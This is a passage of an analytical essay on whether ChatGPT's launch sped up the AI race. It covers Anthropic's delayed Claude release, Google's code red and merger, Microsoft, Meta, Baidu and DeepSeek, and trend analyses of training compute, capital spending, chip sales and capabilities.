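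Amodei told Kamath that by holding Claude back, "probably the world gained a few months", while Reuters suggests that the world lost a few months because Claude existed. Both can be right, because Amodei is comparing what happened with a world where Claude was released earlier, and the Reuters account implies a comparison with a world where Claude didn't exist.

| What Anthropic might have done | Probable date of the first hugely popular chatbot | Compared with 30 November 2022 |
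|---|---|---|
| Released Claude after training it in the summer of 2022 | September to December 2022 | Up to three months earlier, or no change |
| Held Claude back while rumours reached OpenAI (what happened) | 30 November 2022 | – |
| Built no chatbot, or kept it completely secret | By March 2023, if OpenAI launched its assistant with GPT-4 | Up to three and a half months later |

Amodei is comparing the middle row with the top one. His estimate assumes that Anthropic could have released Claude quickly, which is doubtful. After ChatGPT came out, Anthropic no longer had to worry about starting the race and had strong commercial reasons to hurry, but it still didn't launch Claude until March. If it had needed as long after a decision in late August, Claude would have appeared in mid-December, after ChatGPT, and waiting would have gained no time. Holding back a release in the spring or early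 summer could have gained more, if the model really was ready by then.

Even if Anthropic had released Claude promptly, a boom might not have followed. Hardly anyone outside the industry had heard of the company, and it might have sold Claude quietly to businesses, which is roughly what it did in 2023. Amodei's "few months" is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a middle estimate.

The bottom row matters more for the dispute over Anthropic's founding. Without the company, there would have been no rumour, and ChatGPT might have come out in March. In 2023 Amodei said that Anthropic hadn't caused the acceleration around the start of that year. He may have believed this, since he had no way of knowing what Altman had told his staff. But if the Reuters account is right, his company helped cause the launch that began the acceleration.

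### Holding back when rivals know

Another participant in the 2023 discussion ranked a lab's options from least to most likely to speed up AI development: building nothing, building a system in complete secrecy, building one that competitors learn about, demonstrating it publicly, and releasing it to customers. Anthropic seems to have aimed for secrecy and ended up with a system its competitors had heard of. The same participant insisted that OpenAI was responsible for releasing ChatGPT and that Anthropic deserved credit for restraint. Someone accepted this in a reply but pointed out that an action can be very harmful even if worse ones were available.

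It is hard to deny Anthropic credit for not releasing its chatbot first when it could have. But OpenAI couldn't see that restraint. OpenAI had heard that a rival had a chatbot but didn't know the rival planned to hold it back, and a company that wanted to be first was safest assuming that a launch was coming. Anthropic could have announced that it had a chatbot and would not release it before anyone else did, but that would have been odd, since it would have advertised the chatbot to the public and investors, and OpenAI might not have believed it.

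Amodei compared his choice to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two prisoners would both do better if they stayed silent, but each has a reason to betray the other. He complained to Perrigo that the market rewards companies for taking risks and punishes responsible ones. The events of November 2022 fit this complaint, but they also show that bad information could have played a part. A lab willing to wait as long as its rival did could still have launched because of a false rumour that the rival was about to.

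Amodei called the situation in 2022 a "one-time overhang", meaning that AI had abilities the public had not yet seen. He said a couple of other companies could see them too. That limits what Anthropic could have achieved by waiting, since any of those companies could have released a chatbot first. "One-time" also suggests that he doesn't expect the same opportunity again.

Anthropic has since become more reluctant to hold back alone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets the October 2026 prospectus to mean that the company will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will slow its development only if the whole industry does. The 14-day wait it adopted a month later is a small exception. In spring 2026, it restricted its Mythos model to selected organisations because of the model's cybersecurity abilities, but it publicly announced that the model existed. Restricting access can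 keep a dangerous tool from most users even when every rival knows about it, but keeping rivals calm is harder, since a rumour was apparently enough to alarm OpenAI in 2022.

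## How Google and other rivals responded to ChatGPT

Like Anthropic, Google was holding back a chatbot in 2022. It had been working on one for years, and its executives had turned down several requests to let the public try it. Less than four months after ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, Google opened a chatbot to the public. Microsoft, Meta and Baidu also launched new models or products in early 2023. Some of this work was under way before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT did not cause all of it.

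### Google's unreleased chatbots

Daniel De Freitas, a YouTube engineer, started building a chatbot as a side project in about 2018. Google trained it on 40 billion words of public social media conversation and first described it in a 2020 research paper, under the name Meena. The team wanted to release Meena at least in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Google's leaders refused because they thought it fell short of the company's principles on safety and fairness, a former product manager told the Wall Street Journal for a March 2023 report, which Fox Business republished as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*.

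Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, then joined the project. The team gave the chatbot more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA. Shazeer and De Freitas asked Google to let outside researchers use it and to build it into Google Assistant, which had more than 500 million monthly users. They later asked Google to offer a public demonstration. The Assistant team ran experiments with LaMDA, but executives would not go further. In May 2021 Pichai, Google's chief executive, played two prerecorded conversations on stage, in which LaMDA answered questions as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane.

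Shazeer and De Freitas quit late that year. Pichai had personally asked them to stay but did not promise a release. In 2022 their start-up, Character, released chatbots that play figures such as Socrates. When ChatGPT launched, two of the people best able to build a rival had already left Google to build chatbots somewhere with fewer reviews.

Google's executives had reputational and financial reasons to delay releasing a chatbot. They had watched Microsoft withdraw its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users goaded it into praising Hitler, and Google had been through its own public disputes over AI ethics. Advertising also brought in more than 80% of Google's revenue, and people who get a direct answer have less reason to click on an advertisement. Better models may have fewer safety problems, but they make the conflict with advertising worse. So the more advertising influenced the decision, the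 longer Google would have waited without a competitor.

There are signs that Google was moving towards a release anyway. Blake Lemoine, an engineer, told the Journal that the company had considered launching a version of LaMDA at its May 2022 conference, but dropped the idea after his claim that LaMDA was sentient caused a dispute inside the company. His account should be treated with some caution, because Google later fired him and he describes himself as the cause of the decision. That summer Google let small groups try narrow demonstrations of LaMDA in an app called AI Test Kitchen. Elizabeth Reid, Google's vice president of search, said the company had been holding internal demonstrations of search with AI-written answers since early 2022. In October 2022 The Decoder, a German site that covers AI, thought it was only a matter of time before Google sold its generative models as a cloud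 service.

Google had the technology for a public chatbot and several partial routes to releasing one, but it had refused to do so for more than two years. None of this shows that it had set a release date in 2023.

### The code red

In December 2022, New York Times reporters Grant and Metz broke the story that Google's management had declared a "code red". Pichai had joined meetings on AI strategy and upended the work of numerous groups. Until a conference in May, Google moved people from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to help develop and release AI prototypes. It set other employees to work on image generators like OpenAI's DALL-E, which more than three million people had used. Li reported in *Google at 'code red' over ChatGPT as teams reassigned* that Google was also considering limiting prototypes to 500,000 users and offering LaMDA's technology to its cloud customers.

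In January 2023, the Times reported that Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had reviewed the company's AI plans in several meetings and approved ideas for putting chatbot features into search, as ETCentric's *Google Taps Page and Brin to Take on ChatGPT for AI Search* (2023) summarises. The two had not spent much time at Google since 2019. The Times also reported that Google meant to unveil more than 20 products and demonstrate a chatbot version of its search engine that year, in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Google Calls In Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin* (2023).

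Most of this rests on leaks of varying quality. The Times had a memo and an audio recording for Pichai's meetings and the disruption of existing work. For the 20 products, it had a slide presentation and two people who weren't authorised to speak, and for the founders' meetings it had only two unnamed people. The phrase "code red" can't be clearly traced to any of these sources, and Pichai later told a Times podcast that he had never instituted one. *Inside Google's scramble to reinvent its $160 billion search business* (Kahn, 2023) reports that he did say he had been "asking teams to move with urgency". The accounts differ on the label but agree that Pichai told people to hurry because of ChatGPT.

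Google couldn't have created 20 products in seven weeks, so much of what it planned to unveil must have existed already. It had described its image generators before ChatGPT's launch. When an employee asked at a December staff meeting whether Google had missed an opportunity with LaMDA, Jeff Dean, the head of its AI research, said Google had to be more conservative than a small start-up because of "reputational risk" but was "absolutely looking to get these things out into real products", Entrepreneur reported. The code red mainly changed when Google would release products and who would work on releasing them. It is little evidence either way about whether Google's next model became capable any sooner.

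Investors pushed in the same direction. Alphabet's shares fell 12% in the five weeks after ChatGPT came out.

### Bard and a lower bar

Google announced Bard, a chatbot based partly on LaMDA, on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented its new Bing. Kahn writes that Google built Bard quickly after ChatGPT's launch, although it drew on years of research. The announcement included a screenshot in which Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside our solar system. Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value within 48 hours after journalists pointed out the error.

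Jack Krawczyk, who became Bard's product director, had wanted to use LaMDA in Google Assistant since at least 2022. He told Kahn that Google had held back because LaMDA was unreliable and the company was waiting for a signal that users were ready. By early 2023, Google's standard for release had changed much more than the technology. LaMDA-based tools were still inventing restaurants, but the company told the Journal that it often reassesses its conditions for release and that, with so much excitement about AI, it wanted to let testers use Bard even if it wasn't perfect.

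People who worked on Bard described problems caused by hurrying. Some contractors who had rated its answers complained to the National Labor Relations Board that they had lost their jobs for objecting to low pay and unreasonable deadlines. One told the Washington Post that raters might have five minutes to judge a detailed answer on a subject such as the origins of the Civil War. Google replied that the ratings were only one of many data points it used. Google's own workers told Bloomberg that the company was compromising on misinformation and other harms to catch up (Alba and Love, 2023, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*). Contractors in a labour dispute and demoralised staff are not neutral witnesses. But Google's own explanation to the Journal supports their main point, which makes Google's change of standard the best evidence that ChatGPT's launch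 made another lab less careful before release.

The threat to Google's search business that prompted this response was slow to appear. By July 2023, Google's share of the search market had risen slightly to 93.1%, and Bing's was essentially unchanged at 2.8%.

### The merger and Gemini

In April 2023 Google merged its two AI research groups, Google Brain in California and DeepMind in London, into Google DeepMind under Demis Hassabis. Dean, who had led Google's AI research, became chief scientist and gave up managing large teams. Pichai told staff that the merger would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". The new group's main project was Gemini. Google said in May that it was developing Gemini and released it in December.

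Hassabis later gave a more specific reason for the merger, telling Lichtenberg (2026) in *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin* that even Google did not have enough computing power for two frontier projects at once. Scaling would have caused this problem whether or not anyone launched a chatbot. Alphabet's labs had trained Gopher, LaMDA, Chinchilla and PaLM separately when each run was cheaper. But the company kept the two labs apart for nine years after buying DeepMind in 2014, then merged them within five months of ChatGPT's launch. Hassabis described 2023 as a wake-up call.

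The merger is also the clearest case in which the launch may have led to more capable models sooner. Pichai wrote in a later letter to staff that the merger had "helped accelerate our Gemini models", according to Thurrott's *Google Announces a Major AI-Flavored Reorg*. He was announcing another such reorganisation, so he had a reason to describe the first one as a success. But the merger also reduced the number of competitors, because Alphabet went from two labs training frontier models to one.

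Brin's return is harder to attribute to ChatGPT. He told a Stanford audience in 2025 that after stepping back in 2019 he had felt he was "spiraling", and that he went back to the office once it reopened. He might have returned even if ChatGPT had not launched, though perhaps not to write code for Gemini.

### Pichai's different world

In October 2025, Pichai spoke at Salesforce's Dreamforce conference and gave OpenAI credit for being first. He said that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its own chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". He explained that the chatbot "still had a lot of issues" and was not yet good enough for people to have accepted it from Google.

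The remark is ambiguous. If he was counting from November 2022, Google would have launched in the spring of 2023, when it did open Bard, so the code red hardly changed its release date and the main difference ChatGPT made was that OpenAI came first. If he was counting from Bard, Google would otherwise have launched in the summer or autumn and gained a few months by hurrying. Either way, he is claiming that the public would have had a chatbot from a major company by the end of 2023.

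Pichai's explanation fits this claim badly. If Google had been waiting for the issues to go away, it would not have launched a chatbot in 2023. When Gemini came out that December, Google was advertising its progress on what it called factuality, according to Liedtke and O'Brien (2023), in *Google's Gemini AI launches to the public*. Google later admitted that Gemini had "missed the mark" after it produced historically inaccurate images, and its AI summaries in search included advice to eat glue and rocks. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges*, lists these failures as the same issues Pichai had been describing.

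Google could still have launched within a few months for a reason Pichai didn't give. A chat assistant released with GPT-4 in March 2023 would probably have alarmed Google at least as much as ChatGPT did, and the code red would then have come in March or April.

Pichai has reasons to play down the effect of ChatGPT. Google's researchers had invented the transformer, and he had called the company "AI-first" for years, so critics could ask why a start-up released such a product before Google did. A delay of a few months makes the lapse look small and makes Google look careful, when it might have been complacent. He had already made a similar argument in June 2023, when people were saying Google had fallen behind. He told Bloomberg that he felt better positioned for AI than the company had been for the shift to mobile phones (Pastis, 2023). In 2026 he said that Google had looked quiet or behind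 only to outsiders, and had been "putting all the building blocks in place".

He has also described his first reaction in a way that doesn't help this story. He thought the technology was "going to diffuse earlier and faster than we were expecting", according to an interview in Fast Company's *FOR SEEING INTO OUR AI-ASSISTED FUTURE* that ABP Live's *ChatGPT Triggered A 'Code Red' At Google* repeats. This is probably the more reliable of the two statements, since it goes against his interest. If the technology spread earlier than Google expected, Google's plans must have assumed a later date, although he doesn't say how much later.

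If another company was about to alarm Google anyway, ChatGPT probably didn't move staffing and the merger by more than it moved the launch date. An alarm in March 2023 would have moved the same staff in March, and the merger might have followed in the summer or autumn. Merging four months earlier can bring Gemini forward by at most about four months. But if Google would have met no such rival in 2023, its two groups might have stayed apart for years, and ChatGPT's effect on Google's capabilities would have been much larger than the few months Pichai mentioned. His remark doesn't help to choose between these cases, because he was talking about a product.

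ChatGPT's effect on Google's budget is harder to judge from Google's case alone. At the start of 2026, Alphabet planned to spend $175 billion to $185 billion that year, mostly on AI infrastructure, according to the Greek newspaper Ta Nea. But by then it was responding to three years of demand that nobody had seen in 2022.

### Microsoft was already negotiating

Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly discussing a new investment in October 2022, before ChatGPT's launch, although Microsoft's $10 billion investment in January 2023 is often listed first among ChatGPT's effects. The Information's *OpenAI, Valued at Nearly $20 Billion, in Advanced Talks with Microsoft* described the discussions as advanced, and the Wall Street Journal also reported them, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly in advanced talks to raise funding from Microsoft* (2022). Microsoft already had clear commercial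 motives, since a deal could increase the use of Azure, its cloud computing service, and keep OpenAI's business away from Amazon and Google.

The size of the investment was not publicly known in October. In January 2023, Fortune (2023) carried a report that Microsoft might invest up to $10 billion over several years and that the companies had discussed the deal for months. Documents sent to investors had set a target of closing it by the end of 2022. A deal of that size takes more than four weeks to arrange, so Microsoft had most likely decided on a large investment before it saw how many people would use ChatGPT. The launch could have raised the amount or OpenAI's valuation, which had gone from nearly $20 billion in a 2021 share sale to about $29 billion.

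This weakens the comparison between the $1 billion Microsoft invested in 2019 and the $10 billion it invested after ChatGPT. Some of the increase was due to developments between the two investments, including GPT-3 and Copilot, a programming assistant that Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub built on an OpenAI model. The Information called OpenAI's text and image generators "a mainstream hit" in October, so DALL-E had shown some public demand before ChatGPT. But Semafor's *Microsoft eyes $10 billion bet on ChatGPT* described $29 billion as a high valuation for a company that had not worked out its business model, which suggests that outsiders were less convinced than Microsoft.

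Microsoft's speed in changing its products is better evidence that ChatGPT's launch sped up the race. Kahn writes that Microsoft moved almost immediately to put OpenAI's technology into Bing. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google, "I want people to know that we made them dance." Bing had never held more than 3% of the search market, so Microsoft had much less to lose than Google from a chatbot that made mistakes. Microsoft might well have added GPT-4 to Bing in 2023 even without ChatGPT, though it would have had to guess how the public would react.

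### Meta and the Chinese companies

Meta and Baidu had trained large language models before ChatGPT launched. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that later became one of the strongest, was founded afterward.

| Company | Before 30 November 2022 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Released OPT-175B, its replica of GPT-3, in May 2022. In mid-November it put Galactica, a language model for scientific text, online for anyone to try, and withdrew it within three days. | Formed a product team for generative AI and released its LLaMA models to researchers, both in February 2023. |
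| Baidu | Trained ERNIE 3.0 Titan, a model on GPT-3's scale, in 2021. | Moved chips from drug research to a chatbot project and presented Ernie Bot in March 2023. |
| DeepSeek | Its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had reportedly bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips for its own work. | High-Flyer founded it in 2023. Its R1 model of January 2025 came close to OpenAI's best reasoning models at the time. |

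Meta released its language model Galactica to the public two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which supports the view that some company would soon have done this even without OpenAI. But critics attacked Galactica for writing confident nonsense about science, and Meta took it down. If ChatGPT had not appeared when it did, managers at Meta, and probably at other companies, might have concluded that such releases were not worth the trouble. Meta released LLaMA so soon after ChatGPT that it must have begun the underlying research earlier. Meta's new product team is easier to explain as a reaction to ChatGPT.

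It is fairly clear that ChatGPT changed Baidu's product and priorities. There is less reason to think it changed when Baidu could train a model as large as GPT-3, because Baidu could already do so before ChatGPT launched.

DeepSeek, another competitor, was founded after ChatGPT's launch, but the hedge fund that started it seems to have been interested in AI before then. The fund already used AI to trade and owned thousands of AI chips, so it needed less persuading than most investors to open a research lab. ChatGPT may have determined what kind of lab it opened. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has talked more about curiosity and artificial general intelligence than about chatbot revenue, though founders often describe their motives this way.

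### OpenAI's own code red

Three years and a day after ChatGPT's launch, Altman sent OpenAI's staff a memo declaring a code red. Google had released Gemini 3 two weeks earlier and added it to its search engine the same day, and 650 million people were using the Gemini app each month. "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT," Altman wrote, according to The Information. He delayed other projects, including OpenAI's plans for advertising. He also told staff that a new reasoning model, due the following week, beat Gemini 3 in internal tests.

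A model that was ready within a week of the alarm must already have been in development. Altman was changing priorities and release plans, much as Pichai had done with LaMDA's technology. Google had feared for a very profitable business, whereas OpenAI was losing money and counting on raising another $100 billion, although ChatGPT still had 800 million weekly users, far more than Gemini. Despite these different pressures, the two chief executives reacted in the same way, as the structural explanation predicts.

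It happened again within a year, with Google behind. Its Gemini 3.5 Pro model had missed three release dates by August 2026, when Hassabis stopped running DeepMind and became its chairman. Pichai appointed no new chief executive. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over its daily operations and now reports directly to Pichai. One engineer told Nolan that when something at Google underperforms badly, the company usually responds with a huge reorganisation and reallocates computing power. Google did not attribute the change to delays in its models, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026), and a spokesperson denied that power was moving from London to California. If the engineer is right, though, the 2023 merger was partly a company habit that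 any strong rival could have triggered.

Another engineer told Nolan that Google had fallen behind because in the summer of 2025 it was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat, while its rivals worked on coding and on agents that carry out tasks by themselves. This is one person's explanation, and insiders often blame priorities for what might be technical problems. But it suggests that ChatGPT affected the direction of research as well as its speed, since a company that rushes to match a rival's last product may take longer to develop the next capability.

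These later alarms are weaker evidence about 2022 than they look. They involve the same two companies and chief executives, and by 2025 both men knew what a popular chatbot was worth and watched each other's releases closely. Google did not know a popular chatbot's value in 2020, when GPT-3 came out. Its labs responded with larger models of their own, and its executives kept refusing to release LaMDA. Altman's two-week order in November 2022 is a better test of the structural view because it came before anyone had seen the public's response. Even so, OpenAI was a young company with no advertising business to protect, and Google's executives had stayed calm about rival chatbots for years.

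## Spending and computing power before and after November 2022

Executives remember 2022 differently, and most have a reason to favor one version of events. Company accounts and estimates of computing power don't depend on their memories. If ChatGPT's launch set off a race, spending and computing power should have started growing faster some time after 30 November 2022.

The usual test takes only the data from before an event and works out how fast a quantity was growing. It then extends that growth into later years and compares the forecast with what happened. Most quantities in AI grow by a roughly constant factor each year, so analysts fit a straight line to their logarithms:

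ln y = a + bt

Here y is the quantity, t is time in years, a and b are constants estimated from the earlier data, and e^b is the factor by which y grows each year. If later figures lie well above the line, something pushed them up, and the analyst has to look for every possible cause.

Errors in the estimated growth rate compound quickly in such forecasts. If spending was growing by 30% a year and the analyst estimates 40%, the forecast will be about a third too high after four years. And no one can check whether the old growth would have continued.

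| Year | Largest training run published (10²⁴ FLOP) | Capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft ($ billion) | Nvidia's data-centre revenue ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.31 (GPT-3) | 94 | 7 |
| 2021 | 2.0 (FLAN 137B) | 128 | 11 |
| 2022 | 2.7 (Minerva) | 151 | 15 |
| 2023 | 50 (Gemini Ultra) | 147 | 48 |
| 2024 | 38 (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1) | 224 | 115 |
| 2025 | 500 (Grok 4) | 376 | 194 |
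| 2026 | – | over 700 (forecast) | – |

The training figures are estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, and run to September 2025. The 2021 figure, for Google's FLAN, may be too high, because Google made FLAN by further training a LaMDA model that Epoch estimates used about a fifth as much compute.

Capital spending here means cash paid for property and equipment. The totals for 2020 and 2024 come from Voronoi, a data-chart site, and those for 2021 and 2023 come from the companies' filings. The totals for 2022 and 2025 come from Compare the Cloud's *Oracle leads hyperscaler CapEx surge with 431% infrastructure spend growth since 2022*, with Oracle's spending subtracted. The 2026 forecast, from Fortune (2026), uses a slightly wider measure. By that measure, the four firms spent about $410 billion in 2025. Nvidia's financial year ends in late January, so the 2022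 row shows its figure for the year to January 2023.

### Training compute stayed on its old path

The largest published training run grew about eighteenfold between 2022 and 2023, counted by publication date. Much of that growth came from GPT-4, which was trained with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. OpenAI had been preparing GPT-4 for release since August 2022, before ChatGPT launched.

In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI projected the training compute of the largest models forward from GPT-3, which used 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020. At growth of four to five times a year, the largest models would have used between 1 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP by GPT-4's release in March 2023, and between 4 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁵ by Gemini Ultra's in December. Epoch's estimates for the two models, 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵, fall within these ranges. The same calculation for Grok 4, released in July 2025, gives between 4 × 10²⁶ and 1.2 × 10²⁷,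 and Epoch estimates 5 × 10²⁶.

This test is weaker than it looks because Epoch estimated the growth rate of four to five times a year from data that ran to May 2024, which included models released after ChatGPT. Using only data from before GPT-3, it found growth of 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 times for frontier models. Forecasts at three and seven times a year differ more than tenfold by March 2023, a range wide enough to include both GPT-4 and a model three times larger.

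Epoch also tested whether growth had changed speed. For notable AI models, statistical models that allowed a change of slope, a sudden jump or ever-faster growth were not reliably better than one with a single growth rate. For the largest AI models, Epoch found a slowdown in about 2018.

In one of these fits, Epoch allowed a jump in the trend for notable language models, and the best date for it was November 2022. The match with ChatGPT's launch that month is almost certainly a coincidence. The plausible dates ranged from January 2018 to November 2023, and the estimated growth afterwards was 71-fold a year, with a range from 4-fold to nearly 10,000-fold. The fit also scored worse than a plain exponential on a standard measure that rewards close fit and penalises extra complexity.

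Epoch could not rule out an acceleration either. It estimated growth since February 2022 at 4.4 times a year, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 11.8, so it could have missed a shift from fourfold to eightfold growth.

ChatGPT's launch could have affected training compute even if the growth rate stayed the same, because growth might otherwise have slowed. Epoch attributes most of the growth to higher spending, so each further step on the trend costs more than the last. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), Stanford's AI Index puts the computing cost of GPT-4 at about $79 million and that of Gemini Ultra at about $192 million. Grok 4 used ten times as much compute as Gemini Ultra. Companies might have refused to pay for such runs if nobody had shown that the public wanted chatbots, and growth would then have slowed. Extending the earlier trend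 cannot detect this kind of effect.

### Capital spending dipped before it soared

John Dinsdale, chief analyst at Synergy Research Group, told Channel Dive that quarterly capital spending by the biggest cloud companies and the capacity they add have "ballooned" since ChatGPT's launch. Annual totals show that the rise came later than his statement suggests.

By Voronoi's figures, the four firms in the table spent $23.8 billion in 2015 and $151 billion in 2022, which is growth of about 30% a year ((151/23.8)^(1/7) ≈ 1.30). The following forecast assumes that spending kept growing at that rate after 2022.

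| Year | Forecast at 30% a year ($ billion) | Observed ($ billion) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 197 | 147 | 25% below |
| 2024 | 257 | 224 | 13% below |
| 2025 | 334 | 376 | 12% above |
| 2026 | 435 | over 700 | at least 60% above |

The companies that the launch supposedly pushed into a race together spent less in 2023, the first full year after it, than in 2022. Microsoft raised its spending by about 40%, but Amazon and Meta cut theirs. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* points out that Amazon's figure includes its retail business. Amazon had built many warehouses during the pandemic.

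The forecast depends heavily on the years used to make it. Between 2021 and 2022 the firms' spending grew by only 18%. If that rate had continued, they would have spent about $250 billion in 2025, and the actual total was about 50% higher. An analyst who believes spending growth was already slowing by 2022 will therefore find a much larger break from the trend than one who thinks the earlier 30% growth rate would have resumed.

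Growth rates measured after the launch have the same weakness. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* reports growth of 70% a year for the same four firms and Oracle, based on a similar trend fitted to quarterly filings from spring 2023 to early 2026. Spring 2023 was close to a low point, which makes the climb look steeper. The four firms' annual spending grew by about 35% a year from 2022 to 2025, or 60% a year from 2023 to 2025.

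The 2026 figure is much harder to explain away, whichever baseline is used. Capital spending is also taking up more of the companies' cash flow and revenue. Epoch found that their operating cash flow was growing by only 23% a year and that, on these trends, spending would overtake it around the third quarter of 2026. The four firms' capital spending had already risen from 12.7% of revenue in 2021 to 17.2% in 2024, according to Ramaswamy's *Big Tech’s Capex Gusher Tops Last Oil Spree*.

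The mix of spending has also changed. In 2022 the money went on warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud servers as well as AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) found that nearly all of the roughly $80 billion Microsoft quoted for 2025 was for AI and data centres, as was the "vast majority" of Amazon's more than $100 billion. A flat total in 2023 could hide a large shift towards AI, and Nvidia's accounts suggest that it did.

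### Chip sales and start-up funding broke sharply

Nvidia makes most of the chips that train and run large models. Its data-centre revenue grew by about 50% a year in the two years before ChatGPT's launch. At that rate it would have reached $22 billion in the year to January 2024, but Nvidia reported $47.5 billion. In the year to January 2026 it reported about $194 billion, nearly four times what that growth rate would have produced.

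Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue was $3.8 billion in the quarter before ChatGPT's launch, $3.6 billion in the quarter that included it, $4.3 billion from February to April 2023, and $10.3 billion from May to July. A lag of about half a year is plausible, since customers have to decide, order and wait for delivery.

Estimates of the computing power sold show a similar pattern. Epoch AI found that the capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch links the surge to the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and to Nvidia's H100 chip.

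According to Epoch AI, the performance of the leading AI supercomputers has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2019, both before and after ChatGPT's launch, which *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes as a doubling every nine months. So the boom multiplied the number of chips without obviously changing the growth of the biggest clusters or training runs. One reason is that, according to Epoch, most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier labs. Many of the extra chips are used to serve customers or train smaller models, which could have sped up releases and brought in new competitors without making a given capability arrive much sooner.

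Start-up funding jumped first. Private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024, 18.7% more than in 2023 and over eight times as much as in 2022, according to Stanford figures in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026). These figures imply investment of at most $4.2 billion in 2022 and about $28.6 billion in 2023, so it grew nearly sevenfold in 2023 and much more slowly in 2024.

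Part of that jump had other causes. If Stanford counted the whole of Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI, then about a third of the 2023 total came from a deal that the two companies were already negotiating in October 2022. Investment was also already growing fast. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, or about 53% a year. A sevenfold rise is still far above that pace, and this series fits the claim about ChatGPT better than any other here.

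### Studies that treat the launch as an event

Economists have used ChatGPT's release more formally, by comparing firms or people it affected more with those it affected less, before and after. If the two groups were moving in parallel before the release and separated afterwards, economists attribute the gap to the release.

In 2023, Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang estimated how much of each company's work generative AI could do, then compared the US share prices of more and less exposed companies. After ChatGPT's release, the more exposed companies' shares returned about 0.4% a day more. *A Scoping Review of ChatGPT Research in Accounting and Finance* (2024) lists this among several studies with mixed results. Pietrzak found little reaction when companies merely mentioned ChatGPT in official filings, and Bughin found significant returns only for companies that had invested substantially in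 AI.

Interest-rate news could also have moved share prices that week. On the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, Jerome Powell, the chairman of the US Federal Reserve, said the central bank might slow its interest-rate rises as soon as December, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq index gained more than 4%. Companies most exposed to AI also tend to be sensitive to interest rates, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two pieces of news in a short window around the launch. Taboga, who studied market reactions to two later Chinese models, does not treat price changes in windows with other major news as causal estimates, or even as upper limits on the effect.

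Pooling many releases reduces that problem, since unrelated news tends to average out. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) covers 29 releases by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. It sorts US companies by how closely their shares had moved with AI stocks in the previous 13 weeks. The most AI-sensitive companies outperformed the least sensitive in the days around a release, and the gap was much larger for releases by these leading developers than for releases by others. So investors treat frontier releases as news, but the pooled result doesn't isolate their reaction to ChatGPT.

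Investors had noticed AI before the launch, too. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) found that news about AI risks rose sharply after late 2022. It sorted this news into four kinds and found that a share's returns were related to its sensitivity to one of them, even when the analysis used only data up to November 2022.

*Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues, 2026), the most careful study of hiring, gives reason for caution about the method. It examined an OECD index that compares growth in AI-skilled hiring with growth in all hiring, testing four designs on European data with November 2022 as the event date. Three failed the basic check that the groups had followed parallel trends before the launch. The fourth, which looked at employment growth, passed but found no effect after the launch.

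The index's history makes it harder to credit ChatGPT, because its median value across 27 countries was negative in 2021, 2022 and 2023 and turned strongly positive only in 2024. Bertamini and colleagues point out that the index rises both when AI hiring grows and when other hiring shrinks, and that its publisher doesn't release the two counts. Two versions of the index that they obtained differed in sign in at least 81 of 208 cases.

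Studies of ChatGPT's effects on its users can draw on comparison groups, because some people could not use it or were poorly placed to benefit from it. *Impact of the Availability of ChatGPT on Software Development* (2024) uses differences in access between countries, and *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) compares new businesses in areas with and without earlier AI patents. The race to build advanced AI has no such comparison group, because every frontier lab learned of the launch within days.

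Apple is the nearest thing to a comparison case. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) describes a "regime shift beginning in 2023" in the AI spending of Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, although the four firms' combined capital spending rose only from 2024. It found no comparable shift at Apple. Apple also saw how popular ChatGPT was, so the launch alone can't have been enough to make a rich technology company join the race. However, Apple doesn't sell cloud computing, which may explain why it reacted differently from Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

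### Capabilities sped up in 2024

Epoch AI combines many test results into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. GPT-6 Astra reached 166 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score rose roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before.

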